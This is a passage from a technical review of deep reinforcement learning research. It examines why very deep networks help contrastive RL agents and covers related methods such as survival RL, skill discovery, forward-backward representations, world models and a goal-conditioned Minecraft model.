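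SimBa-v2, one of the agents that Fu and colleagues tested, rescales its weights to a fixed length after every update. When Wang and colleagues used this rescaling instead of layer normalisation, agents with 16 and 32 layers reached the same scores in 13 to 25 per cent fewer steps.

The last blocks of very deep networks may contribute less than the first. Each block contributes by adding a correction F to its input. In the critic, these corrections generally got smaller towards the end of the network, most clearly in networks with 256 layers. The pattern was weaker in the actor. The researchers did not test how many of the late blocks they could remove without harm.

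### Better exploration or better learning?

An agent that learns better also explores better, because it reaches new places and then trains on what it found there. A deep agent might therefore succeed only because it collects better experience. To find out, Wang and colleagues trained three agents at the same time on each of three tasks:

- A collector acted in the environment and stored its experience in a replay buffer, the stock of recent episodes that the algorithm trains on.
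- A deep learner with 32 layers trained on the collector's buffer and never acted for itself.
- A shallow learner with 4 layers did the same.

Both learners trained on the same experience with the same loss, so any difference between them had to come from the networks. When the collector had 32 layers, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one on Humanoid, Ant Big Maze and Arm Push Easy. When the collector had 4 layers, both learners did about equally badly.

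Depth therefore helps an agent both collect better experience and learn more from it. A deep network still can't make up for experience that leaves out most of the environment. When the agent collects its own data, as in an ordinary run, each advantage strengthens the other. A slightly more capable humanoid, for example, reaches more distant places, which give it better examples to learn from. This could partly explain why scores rise so steeply once a network is deep enough.

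One weakness of the experiment is that the deep collector's experience may suit the deep learner better than the shallow one, because it comes from states that a deep agent tends to visit. A learner that never acts also has a harder time correcting its mistakes, since it can't find out what would happen if it followed its own policy. A shallow agent that started with the same experience and then practised for itself might close some of the gap.

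Wang and colleagues also looked at what the critics had learned. In Ant U4-Maze, the robot has to start by walking away from the goal to get around a wall. A 4-layer critic gave high scores to places near the start, which are close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of the wall. An actor that follows this critic walks into the wall. A 64-layer critic gave its highest scores to the goal, and its scores fell gradually along the inner edge of the maze, roughly as the walking distance to the goal increased.

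The critics' embeddings also differed. In one successful Humanoid episode, the shallow critic's embeddings of states near the goal were tightly clustered, while the deep critic's were spread out. The researchers take this as a sign that deep networks devote more of their capacity to the states that matter most for the task, though a picture of a single episode can't establish that.

### Goals farther apart than any in training

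In another experiment, the ant trained in a U-shaped maze with goals at most 3 units from where it started. The researchers then tested it on goals on the far side of the wall, at least 4 units away. To reach the farthest goal, the ant had to cover 6 units by combining several short trips into a long one.

Agents with 4 layers reached only the easiest of these goals. Those with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 did well and sometimes reached the hardest goal. Wang and colleagues call this partial stitching. CRL has no built-in way to join trips from different episodes, but deeper critics may better represent the distances between far-apart states.

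The 3-unit limit applied to the goals the researchers set, but the critic trains on whatever states the ant reaches later in an episode, and an ant that overshot its goal could wander farther than 3 units. Some longer trips may therefore have entered the training data, perhaps more of them for deep agents, which move better. The test also covered only one maze, parts of which the ant already knew. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* notes that nobody has yet tested the method under widely varied conditions.

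### What it costs

| Layers, Humanoid U-Maze | Training time in hours |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 6.1 |
| 64 | 17.3 |
| 256 | 73.8 |
| 512 | 120.9 |
| 1,024 (actor 512) | 134.2 |

The 1,024-layer agent took about 42 times as long to train as the 4-layer one. These runs were also shorter than those in the main comparison, where 64 layers took 47 hours in the same maze. With the same amount of training as in that comparison, 1,024 layers would take about 15 days. The last increase in training time in the table looks too small, at 11 per cent for two thirds more layers in total. Faster hardware might explain it.

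Adding layers slows training less when the simulator takes up much of the training time. On Arm Binpick Hard, training took 18 hours with 4 layers and 30 hours with 64 layers. Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the compute it requires. They suggest distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, as a possible remedy.

SAC trains much faster because it uses small networks, so the researchers also measured how long 64-layer CRL took to pass SAC's final score. On seven of the ten tasks, CRL did this in less time than SAC's whole training run. On three of those seven, all ant mazes, the time is given as 0.00 hours, which suggests that SAC had barely scored. On Humanoid, CRL took 6.4 hours to pass the score SAC had reached in half an hour.

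On the other two tasks, Humanoid U-Maze and Humanoid Big Maze, 64-layer CRL did not beat SAC, though Wang and colleagues write that it eventually reached comparable performance. They also trained their 1,024-layer agent on the U-Maze, so their most striking demonstration of depth was on a task where a conventional agent with a small network, trained on a reward, was already competitive.

All the experiments ran in simulation, which could generate hundreds of millions of steps within hours. Latent Space reports that deep networks improved results substantially only after more than 15 million steps, which would take far longer to collect on a physical robot. In most of the tasks, the agent could also practise on easier goals along the way. Arm Binpick Hard, where the two bins are small and far apart, came closest to lacking such goals, and depth helped there too.

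Even the deepest agent has few parameters by the standards of language models. If its layers were 256 units wide, like those in the other experiments, each of the critic's two encoders had about 67 million weights and the actor had about 34 million. The total would be about 168 million, roughly the size of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five in 2019. Another winner of a NeurIPS Best Paper Award in 2025 used language models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters to test a small design change.

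## Was denser feedback the reason that depth helped?

Contrastive RL (CRL) gives an agent feedback on every move, and its agents benefited from much deeper networks. This fits the argument that sparse rewards keep RL networks small. But dense feedback alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Wang and colleagues tried several other methods that learn from every move, and most did not benefit from depth.

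### Other algorithms with deeper networks

| Method | What it learns from | Data | Effect of more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Rewards, by TD learning | Its own | None, or worse |
| SAC and TD3 with hindsight relabelling | Recalculated rewards, by TD learning | Its own | None, or worse |
| Goal-conditioned supervised learning | Actions that led to a goal | Its own | Little or none |
| Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning | Actions that led to a goal | Its own | Better on Arm Push Easy |
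| Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning | Actions that led to a goal | Fixed recordings | Better in one ant maze |
| Plain behavioural cloning | An expert's actions | Fixed recordings | No gain |
| Quasimetric RL | Travel times between states | Both kinds | No gain |
| Contrastive RL | Which future followed which action | Its own | Better on all ten tasks |
| Contrastive RL | Which future followed which action | Fixed recordings | Much worse in two environments, slightly better in a third |

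TD3 is an actor-critic method similar to SAC. With hindsight relabelling, both learn from episodes in which the agent missed its goal, but neither performed better with networks deeper than four layers.

Relabelling provides much less feedback than contrastive RL. If one relabelled move in 100 ends at its new goal, the reward carries about 0.08 bits per move, or 80 bits in an episode of 1,000 moves. That is far more than the single bit from a pass-or-fail result, but a contrastive match can carry up to 9 bits per move. One could therefore argue that the feedback for SAC and TD3 was still too sparse.

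That defence does not work for imitation. The humanoid has 17 actuators, so each action is 17 numbers. If a policy had to predict each number as one of 16 levels, an action could carry up to 68 bits. Yet the two goal-conditioned imitation methods achieved no meaningful performance on Humanoid or Ant Big Maze. Many of those bits may be useless, because an untrained agent's actions are largely random and no network can learn to predict random numbers.

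Wang and colleagues also tried CMD-1, which trains a quasimetric network with a contrastive loss. Depth helped CMD-1, although the agent did poorly in Ant U5-Maze. Quasimetric RL, which uses a similar network without the contrastive loss, gained nothing from depth. This suggests that the loss mattered more than the type of network.

### Why did depth fail on recorded data?

The results on fixed recordings are harder to reconcile with the feedback argument, because the loss was the same as in the successful experiments and each match could provide as many bits of feedback. Going from 4 layers to 64 sharply reduced performance in two of three environments from OGBench, a set of recorded robot tasks. Deepening only the critic didn't solve the problem, nor did starting the last layers of the critic's encoders with very small weights. In all these variants, 4-layer networks often did best.

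Dense feedback per move is therefore not enough. The total amount of feedback may still matter. Standard recordings contain 1 to 5 million moves, according to Park and colleagues, while the online agents made 100 to 400 million. With 256 units per layer, a 64-layer agent has about 12.6 million weights in its three networks. At 9 bits per move, a million moves would supply at most 0.7 bits per weight, and 100 million would supply at most 71. Both figures are far too high, because neighbouring moves provide much the same information, but the hundredfold difference between them still holds. A deep network that trains repeatedly on a small set of recordings can also memorise them.

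More data alone does not make contrastive RL succeed either. It was one of four standard methods that Park and colleagues trained on up to a billion recorded moves. It did much better than the TD methods at steering a humanoid through a giant maze but failed completely with the eight cubes. But its networks had only four layers, so this experiment does not show whether a deep contrastive agent would benefit from that much data.

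### Loss, bootstrapping and fresh data

Other possible explanations for why depth helped are contrastive RL's classification loss, its lack of bootstrapping, and the fresh experience its agents collect.

Wang and colleagues favour the loss function as the explanation. They regard their results as a second piece of evidence that classification helps RL scale, after Farebrother and colleagues found that deep Atari agents improved with size when cross-entropy replaced squared error. Those agents still bootstrapped, so bootstrapping does not always prevent depth from helping. But a classification loss may not be enough, since the contrastive agents that got worse on recorded data also used one.

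The evidence against bootstrapping comes mainly from the combination lock, the toy task in which Park and colleagues varied how far the agent looked ahead. Ordinary TD learning and the version that looked 64 moves ahead fitted their own targets about equally well, but ordinary TD learning had much larger errors relative to the true values, and a bigger network reduced them little or not at all. This could explain why extra layers did nothing for SAC and TD3, since fitting the targets more closely helps little if the targets are wrong. But plain behavioural cloning, which has no such targets, did not gain from depth either.

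Fresh data alone does not explain the difference, because SAC and TD3 also collected their own. In the experiment with a shared replay buffer, a deep network that never acted learned more than a shallow one, as long as another deep agent kept refilling the buffer. An agent may therefore not need to collect its own data if the data is varied and keeps changing.

No single feature accounts for all these results, so depth may help only when several are present. Wang and colleagues did not include C-learning, the forerunner of contrastive RL, which would make a useful comparison because it combines classification with bootstrapping. If C-learning agents also improved with depth on the same robot tasks, bootstrapping could not be the main obstacle.

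### Survival Reinforcement Learning

Survival Reinforcement Learning (SRL), which Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues published in May 2026, tests whether the contrastive loss is necessary. For each future move t, its critic estimates the hazard, the probability of arriving at the goal on that move if the agent has not arrived before. With T as the time of the first arrival, this is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

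The probability that the agent has still not arrived after move t is

S(t) = (1 − h(0))(1 − h(1)) … (1 − h(t))

and the value of an action is

Q = −[S(0) + γS(1) + γ²S(2) + …]

so every move spent away from the goal lowers the value.

Training makes the recorded arrival times as likely as possible. Suppose the critic's hazards for the next three moves are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If the agent arrived on the third move, the predicted probability of that outcome is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.288, and the loss is 1.80 bits. If the record ends after three moves without an arrival, statisticians call it censored, because the agent might still have arrived on the fourth. The probability of that record is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.432, and the loss is 1.21 bits.

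Most training goals are states from later in the same episode, and a tenth are random states that the agent may never have reached. Unlike contrastive RL, the method needs a rule for how close the agent must get to a goal to count as reaching it. It provides about as much feedback per example as contrastive RL, since each answer is one of 1,000 arrival times or "not yet" and so carries at most 10 bits.

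Depth helped here too. On Humanoid, the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal rose from under 40 per cent with 4 layers to 100 per cent with 32. But the robot lunged and fell, so it spent almost no time at the goal at any depth. Once the researchers counted only arrivals that lasted 32 moves, agents began to succeed with 8 layers, and those with 32 layers spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the goal.

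On Arm Push Easy, a better objective made extra depth unnecessary. When an arrival had to last 20 moves, a 4-layer agent spent about 800 steps at the goal, and adding layers did not improve the result. Contrastive RL needed 16 layers for a comparable score.

SRL with 32 layers clearly beat contrastive RL with up to 64 layers on seven of 12 tasks and was competitive on most of the others. It did worse on Arm Push Hard, where the arm rarely touched the cube by chance. After a billion moves of training each, SRL reached the goal in over 80 per cent of episodes in an ant maze four times its usual size, while contrastive RL reached it in under 30 per cent.

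Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues credit the classification loss and the fact that their method does not push all unmatched embeddings apart. But the methods compared also differ in other ways. SRL's critic combines its two encoders more elaborately, and its discount factor, γ, is usually 0.999, compared with 0.99 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. This could matter a great deal in large mazes. With γ = 0.99, only 13 per cent of contrastive RL's positive examples lie more than 200 moves ahead, roughly the number a good ant needs to cross a standard maze. Only 0.03 per cent lie more than 800 moves ahead, a plausible distance in the enlarged maze. With γ = 0.999, the shares would be 82 and 45 per cent.

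SRL therefore shows that depth can help without a contrastive loss. But it uses classification, dense feedback and fresh data, and it does not bootstrap, so it cannot show which of these features makes depth help.

### Getting more from fewer layers

*ANCRe* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller network can sometimes match deep networks with the same feedback. This should not be possible if deep networks helped because dense feedback gave them more to store.

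In an ordinary residual network, each block adds its result to the output of the block before it. ANCRe lets each block draw on the outputs of all earlier blocks, with weights learned during training. A 16-layer network with four blocks needs only about ten extra parameters for this. On Humanoid, Ant Big Maze, Arm Push Hard and Arm Binpick Hard, 16-layer contrastive agents with the learned connections matched or beat ordinary 64-layer ones.

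Ordinary residual networks therefore seem to waste some of their depth. Zhang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on three-layer linear networks, which have no activation functions. With a shortcut around one layer, the error from some starting points falls no faster than 1/t², where t is training time, whereas with a shortcut around two layers it falls exponentially. They have not proved anything similar for the non-linear networks that RL agents use.

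On two of the tasks, the result may be less dramatic than it sounds. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, performance in Ant Big Maze already jumped at 8 layers and the humanoid walked upright with 16, so ordinary networks did not need 64 layers to get much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also tuned one setting of their method separately for each task.

Direction-conditioned policies, which Swaminathan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, improve results with an even shallower network. They give the actor the goal's direction and distance in the critic's embedding space. The full method also sends the agent to waypoints during training, chosen from places it has visited before. With only two hidden layers, agents trained this way had higher final success than standard contrastive RL on seven of nine tasks. The waypoints made learning more reliable. Agents reached the goal in all 45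 training runs with waypoints, and in 38 of 45 with only the direction and distance inputs.

The new input gives the actor information that the critic has already learned, without adding feedback. This suggests that the shallow agents did poorly partly because their actors could not use what their critics had learned. The critics also improved. In a U-shaped maze, the correlation between their distances and true walking distances rose from 0.47 to 0.76, which resembles the improvement that Wang and colleagues saw with deeper critics. But average success in that maze barely changed, so more accurate distances do not guarantee better control.

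On Humanoid U-Maze, the method raised success only from 0 to 8.4 per cent, with an uncertainty of 9.6 points. The agents spent 4 steps at the goal on average, compared with 159 for Wang and colleagues' 64-layer agent. The hardest tasks may still need depth, and Swaminathan and colleagues leave combining the method with deeper networks to future work.

### More information in each example

*Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing the feedback itself. Its critic receives several consecutive actions instead of one and is trained to pick the future state that followed. The number of candidate states stays the same, so the maximum number of bits per match does too. But three actions usually reveal more than a single action about where the agent is heading, so the critic can learn more from each match.

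The researchers measured this on recordings of a robot arm moving a cube. Compared with a critic that saw only the state, seeing one action raised the share of correct matches by about 4.5 percentage points, and seeing 30 raised it by about 9.5. But giving the critic more information did not always help the agent succeed at the task. Success peaked at about 72 per cent with five actions and fell almost to zero with 30, because the actor could not learn to produce such long sequences. When the researchers transferred the 30-action critic's knowledge to a critic that judged five actions at a time, success recovered to about 50 per cent.

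The extra information was still useful, however. On three sets of recordings, the researchers used a critic trained on several actions to train another that evaluated single actions. The resulting agents chose one action at a time, but they outperformed standard contrastive RL by roughly 30 to 100 per cent for most of training.

Korniak and colleagues also varied depth from 2 to 16 layers in agents that collected their own data. On Humanoid, agents that used three actions did at least as well as standard ones at every depth. On Ant Hardest Maze, a 2-layer agent with three actions matched a 16-layer agent with one. More informative examples may therefore replace some depth, whereas the feedback argument mainly predicts that they should make depth more useful. However, the test is seriously confounded because the three-action agents also carried out three actions in a row before choosing again.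 When they chose again after every action, they did worse than standard contrastive RL.

### Has anyone repeated the depth result?

These later studies confirm parts of Wang and colleagues' result, but none independently repeats the whole comparison from 4 layers to 64. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues took most of their contrastive RL figures from Wang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues ran their own contrastive agents with 16 and 64 layers but had no 4-layer baseline. Korniak and colleagues stopped at 16 layers, and two of them, Eysenbach and Bortkiewicz, also worked on the original study.

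Wang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on their simulator. On Humanoid, depth helped with two combinations of software versions, although agents needed more steps to learn with one of them.

### An experiment that changes only the feedback

Contrastive RL offers a simple way to vary the density of feedback. In a batch of 512 examples, the critic normally compares each state–action pair with all 512 future states. Researchers could keep the batch at 512 but let each pair see only some of the candidates:

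| Candidates per pair | Most bits per match |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 64 | 6 |
| 512 | 9 |

A perfect critic would learn the same thing in every case, because the best score depends on how likely the agent is to reach a goal, not on the number of candidates. Only the amount it could learn from each match would change. Wang and colleagues' batch-size experiment also varied the number of candidates, but it changed how many examples the network averaged over as well.

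Each version would need a shallow and a deep network, such as 4 and 64 layers. All the networks should train on the same stream of experience, collected by a separate agent, because otherwise a better learner would also collect better data. If dense feedback makes depth useful, the deep network's lead should be small with two candidates and grow as candidates are added. If the lead is just as large with two candidates as with many, something other than dense feedback must explain it.

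Fewer candidates would also make each update noisier. To test whether noise mattered, researchers could repeat the two-candidate runs with larger batches, using the same experience and the same number of updates. If that restored the deep network's lead, noise would have been the obstacle. Two candidates per pair would still give feedback on every move, so a further version should train on only one match per episode. That would reduce the feedback to the single bit that a pass or fail provides, without introducing a reward or bootstrapping.

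## What other training signals can an agent draw from its own experience?

Contrastive RL trains a critic to identify which future state followed which action. An agent can learn to predict many other parts of its experience, and researchers have found several ways to turn these predictions into behaviour.

| Approach | What a network learns to predict | Where the right answer comes from | How this becomes behaviour |
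|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary tasks | The next reward, or how much an action will change the picture | The frames that follow | The predictions train layers that a reward-driven policy also uses |
| Skill discovery | Which skill the agent is carrying out | A number the algorithm drew at random | The agent earns a reward for being recognisable |
| Forward-backward representations | How often the agent will visit each state | The states that follow | The agent works out a policy when someone supplies a reward |
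| Self-set goals | How often the agent will fail at a goal | The agent's own attempts | The agent practises on goals of medium difficulty |
| World models | What an action will lead to | The observation that follows | A planner looks for actions that lead to the goal |

All of these approaches except self-set goals give feedback on nearly every move, so the argument about bits implies that they should make larger networks worthwhile. Researchers have tested this less often than whether the predictions help an agent learn at all.

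### Predictions alongside a reward

UNREAL, a DeepMind agent from 2016, learned from a game's reward, but Jaderberg and colleagues also trained its network on additional tasks. In one of these, pixel control, they divided the middle of the screen into 400 small cells, and the network learned to estimate how much each action would change the pixels in each cell over the coming moves. Learning these estimates trained the image-processing layers, which the main policy shared, but the agent never used the estimates to choose its actions.

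For reward prediction, the researchers drew half of the examples from moments just before a reward, however rare those moments were. Repeating rare examples adds no information, but without it nearly all of the network's updates would come from frames that no reward followed.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game, the additional tasks raised the average score from 54 to 87 per cent of an expert human's. UNREAL also needed only about a tenth of the experience to match the ordinary agent's best score. (The paper says that the average more than doubled, but only the median did, from 45 to 92 per cent.)

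When Jaderberg and colleagues instead trained the network to reconstruct the image on the screen, the agent learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than one with no additional task. Each frame held about 169,000 bits before compression, far more than any reward, so the number of bits clearly did not determine whether a signal helped. They suspect that the network concentrated on irrelevant parts of the picture, because objects that earned points were rarely in view.

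The main objection to predicting everything is that it uses up capacity on details that make no difference to the task. This should matter less in a larger network, which has room for both those details and what the task requires. UNREAL's network had only two convolutional layers and a few hundred other units, while DreamerV3, which also learns by reconstruction, kept improving as it grew to 400 million parameters.

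Pixel control has a similar weakness. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that giving it too much weight could draw an agent towards places where the picture changes at random. Pixel control still helped in Labyrinth, where the walls and floors shimmer and pulse, so the danger seems manageable when a reward also guides the agent.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

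An agent with no reward at all can learn a set of different behaviours. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN that works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a skill number z at random, and the policy receives z as an input throughout the episode.
2. After each move, a second network, the discriminator, looks at the state and gives a probability q(z|s) to every skill.
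3. The agent earns a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill.
4. The discriminator trains to guess better, and the policy trains to earn more reward.

With four skills, p(z) is 0.25. The reward is zero if the discriminator can only guess, about 1.5 bits if it gives the right skill a probability of 0.7, and 2 bits if it is certain. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) explains that the average reward estimates the logarithm of the effective number of skills, so 1.5 bits corresponds to about 2.8 distinct skills. With 64 skills, a move could earn up to 6 bits, the same limit as for a contrastive match among 64 candidates.

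The full objective has three terms:

F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S, Z)

The first term is the entropy of the skill number, which is as high as possible because the algorithm draws every skill equally often. The second is the uncertainty about the skill that remains once the state is known. Subtracting the second from the first gives the mutual information between skills and states. The third term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. To remain recognisable despite random actions, a skill has to stay well away from the states that other skills visit.

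Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A simulated four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk in curves, but never in a straight line. Agents needed networks with 300 units per layer, rather than 128, to learn many different skills. That fits the idea that a richer signal gives a network more to store, although the researchers published no detailed comparison of network sizes.

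The skills also helped with sparse rewards. In one task, the ant had to visit five points in order and earned a reward only when it reached each one. Eysenbach and colleagues trained another policy to choose a skill every 100 moves, and this policy beat standard methods that learned the task from scratch.

### Different but useless

Diverse skills are not necessarily useful. The ant's state contains 111 numbers, so its skills can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with where it goes. On the five-point task, the ant did better when the discriminator's only input was the ant's centre of mass. But choosing that input meant deciding which differences mattered, which takes some knowledge of the task.

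DIAYN also discourages skills from sharing states, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, even though useful behaviours often share them. Skills can still share states if this leads to more reward later. In a test by Eysenbach and colleagues, all the skills went down the same hallway because they could earn more reward by spreading out in the room beyond it.

A more serious problem is that mutual information does not measure distance. A robot could earn the full 2 bits by holding four slightly different poses, as long as the discriminator could tell them apart. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) report in *METRA* that these methods often learn such simple, static behaviours.

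METRA rewards distance instead, measured by the number of moves between states. An encoder φ gives each state a position in a small space, and training keeps states that are one move apart within a distance of 1. States that are ten moves apart can therefore be at most 10 apart in this space. Each skill z is a direction, and a move from s to s′ earns

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

If z points along the first axis and a move takes the agent from (3, 2) to (3.8, 2.5), the reward is 0.8. Moving back earns −0.8. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the net distance travelled in direction z, so a robot that only fidgets earns almost nothing.

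Park and colleagues believe METRA was the first unsupervised method to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid using only camera images. Methods that only searched for new states failed to cover a simulated ant's possible states, even when they received its joint positions directly. Such a method can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without moving the ant far.

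METRA's choice of distance is also an assumption about which behaviours will be useful. It favours those that take the agent many moves away, such as running across a field, over small but important ones, such as turning a key.

### Policies for rewards that nobody has specified yet

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) presents a method that can produce a policy for a new reward without further training. It uses the fact that an action's value depends on how often the agent will visit each state afterwards and on the reward for each visit.

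Suppose an agent reaches a fork. After a left turn, it can expect 3 visits to square A and 1 to square B. After a right turn, it can expect 0.5 visits to A and 4 to B. Later visits count for less in these totals.

| Reward | Value of turning left | Value of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at A, 0 at B | 3 | 0.5 |
| −1 at A, 1 at B | −2 | 3.5 |

An agent that can predict how often it will visit each state can evaluate both turns under any reward. But those visits depend on what it does after the fork, and the best choice there depends on the reward. The method therefore learns a family of policies, each identified by a list of numbers z. A forward network F(s, a, z) represents where policy z goes after taking action a in state s, and a backward network B(s′) represents a state s′ it might reach. Their inner product, F(s, a, z) · B(s′), estimates the number of visits to s′, relative to how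 common s′ is in the stored experience.

When someone supplies a reward function r, the algorithm averages r(s′)B(s′) over the stored states and uses the result as z. The inner product F(s, a, z) · z is then the sum of the predicted visits to each state, weighted by that state's reward, which is the Q-value. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Contrastive RL estimates a similar ratio for one goal at a time, without bootstrapping. The forward-backward method uses TD learning, so its training targets change as it learns. It also has to represent every possible reward as a list of numbers of fixed length, which loses detail in rewards that depend on fine distinctions.

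In December 2024, Meta released Meta Motivo, a model that uses this approach to control a simulated humanoid. Most of the ways a humanoid could move are useless, so Meta also trained the model's policies to resemble motion-capture recordings of people, which means it did not learn from its own experience alone. The trained model could copy a movement, take up a pose or pursue a new reward without further training.

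### Agents that set their own goals

An agent that chooses its own goals can keep them at a level where it has something to learn. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) calls such agents autotelic. The paper's agent, CARL, learned to create and steer moving patterns in Lenia, a simulated world in which each cell of a grid changes according to its neighbours.

In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained an autotelic agent, ULEE, in small grid worlds with rooms, objects and rules for how the objects interact. A separate search policy looks for states that would be difficult goals for the main agent. Another network predicts how often the main agent would fail at each goal after some practice. The algorithm then picks a goal with a predicted failure rate between 10 and 90 per cent.

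This range leaves out goals that the agent almost always or almost never reaches, because a pass or fail on those carries little information. The main agent does not know the goal, so it has to find the goal by exploring and then reach it again in later episodes.

On new tasks, ULEE reached more than twice as many goals within 20 episodes as an agent acting at random or one trained with DIAYN. Its average return rose as much as threefold over 30 episodes of practice. ULEE also kept improving with more pretraining, up to 5 billion steps, while DIAYN stagnated or got worse. But in two of the three sets of tasks, ULEE earned no reward on 60 per cent of the tasks.

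In ULEE, a person still has to decide what can count as a goal. Pappalardo tried two definitions, one based on the number of each kind of object in the grid and the other on the grid's exact layout, including the agent's position.

| Test task | Average return, object counts | Average return, exact layout |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a door | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlocking a door and picking up an object | 0.68 | 0.00 |
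| Crossing a large empty room | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Object counts presumably encouraged the agent to interact with things, while exact layouts encouraged it to move around. The results for the empty room varied widely between runs, but the difference on the first two tasks is too large to be chance. An agent that chooses its own goals can still learn the wrong things if the goal space does not suit the tasks it will face.

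### World models and human video

A world model predicts what will follow an action, so an agent can test plans without carrying them out. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, first learned to predict missing parts of more than a million hours of internet video. It predicts an internal representation of the missing part instead of its pixels, which lets it ignore unpredictable details such as the leaves in LeCun's example. Meta then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the representation changes after each action.

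The robot is given an image of the goal. Its planner generates many short sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and keeps the ones that end closest to the goal's representation. It then generates similar sequences and repeats the selection a few times. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. In laboratories absent from the training data, robot arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. For these longer tasks, people also had to supply images of the intermediate steps.

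V-JEPA 2 needs no reward, but nearly all of its training data shows what people chose to do and film. The same is true of newer models that predict video and robot actions together. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that learned from video, images and sound before adapting to robots. In September 2026, the model set a record on NVIDIA's robot benchmark RoboLab-120 with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model, which suggests that pretraining can matter more than size.

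Runway's *Praxis-1* takes a similar approach. It succeeded in 46.2 per cent of 1,200 attempts on the same benchmark, according to *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026). After 30 minutes of examples, it also cleared a messy pile of planks in six out of ten attempts.

*Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* introduces PsiBorg, which receives a goal image and predicts how long reaching the goal will take. It then uses that estimate to choose its actions, which works much better than using the goal image alone. Survival Reinforcement Learning also trains its critic on arrival times, but these come from the agent's own attempts.

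### Pantograph's Minecraft model

*A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026), from the robotics company Pantograph, applies relabelling to videos of people playing Minecraft. The method treats a later frame of a video as the goal of the earlier part, so it needs no reward. From these pairs, a model can learn roughly how likely a player is to reach the goal, and what the next frame will look like if the player is pursuing it. Pantograph's model, Pan, has 4 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the 1,024-layer contrastive agent.

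Videos do not record which keys the player pressed, so Pantograph taught the model to act using a smaller set of recordings that include actions. The videos also show both experts and beginners, who have different chances of reaching the same goal. To account for this, Pantograph lets the model infer a player's skill from the video so far.

Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects and build structures that match a picture. It was never specifically trained on some of these goals. Alex, one of the company's founders, said in an online discussion that the training data was about 500,000 hours of video. Nobody had to select good goal images. Many of the resulting predictions are trivial, but enough are difficult that the model still learns from them.

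That is 1.8 billion seconds of video. If each second provided 9 bits, the most a contrastive match among 512 candidates can provide, the total would be about 4 bits per parameter, roughly what a language model can store. This estimate is rough because neighbouring seconds have much in common, but it shows how video could provide enough information to train a model of this size, while one reward per episode would provide too little.

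Pan's goal-directed behaviour therefore comes mostly from watching people, so its success doesn't show that an agent could get as far by exploring on its own. Alex concedes that Pan is much less consistent than the hand-programmed characters in today's games, though it can do a wider variety of things. Pan also doesn't understand language yet.

Other systems have gone further in Minecraft with different methods. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learned to obtain diamonds by practising inside a world model built from recorded play. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. But Dreamer agents need a reward for each task, as Alex points out, while Pan needs only a picture.

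*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reported that four language-model agents had defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final challenge, in just over 27 hours. The agents did this by writing 2,783 programs that controlled their players through an existing software library. Pan is more relevant to robots, which have to react quickly to what they see and have no such library for most of what they do.

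### Will robots follow language models?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robotics will repeat the history of language models, with large-scale imitation first and RL in simulation afterwards. If so, robots would get their basic skills from people, as language models got theirs from text, rather than having to discover them through their own exploration.

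Vedder argues that imitation alone will leave robots too unreliable. Developers can have people correct a robot's mistakes and add the corrections to its training data, but they can't do this for every new task. RL improved the reliability of language models, and Vedder expects it to do the same for robots once developers can turn real scenes into simulations, train robots in them and transfer the learned behavior back to the real world.

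As in language models, this order helps because a robot that already succeeds sometimes can learn from a sparse reward. Results in Minecraft also support this order. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) reports that RL fine-tuning on automatically generated tasks made agents four times as successful at interacting with objects, and that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar worlds.

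Companies have begun to build the simulations. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated versions. World Labs acquired the system in July 2026 when it bought the robotics company SceniX.

Simulation may be the weakest part of the forecast. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the skill to a real robot without changes, but that this approach works less well for many other tasks. Simulating walking mostly requires an accurate model of the robot's body and the ground, whereas simulating laundry folding also requires one of cloth.

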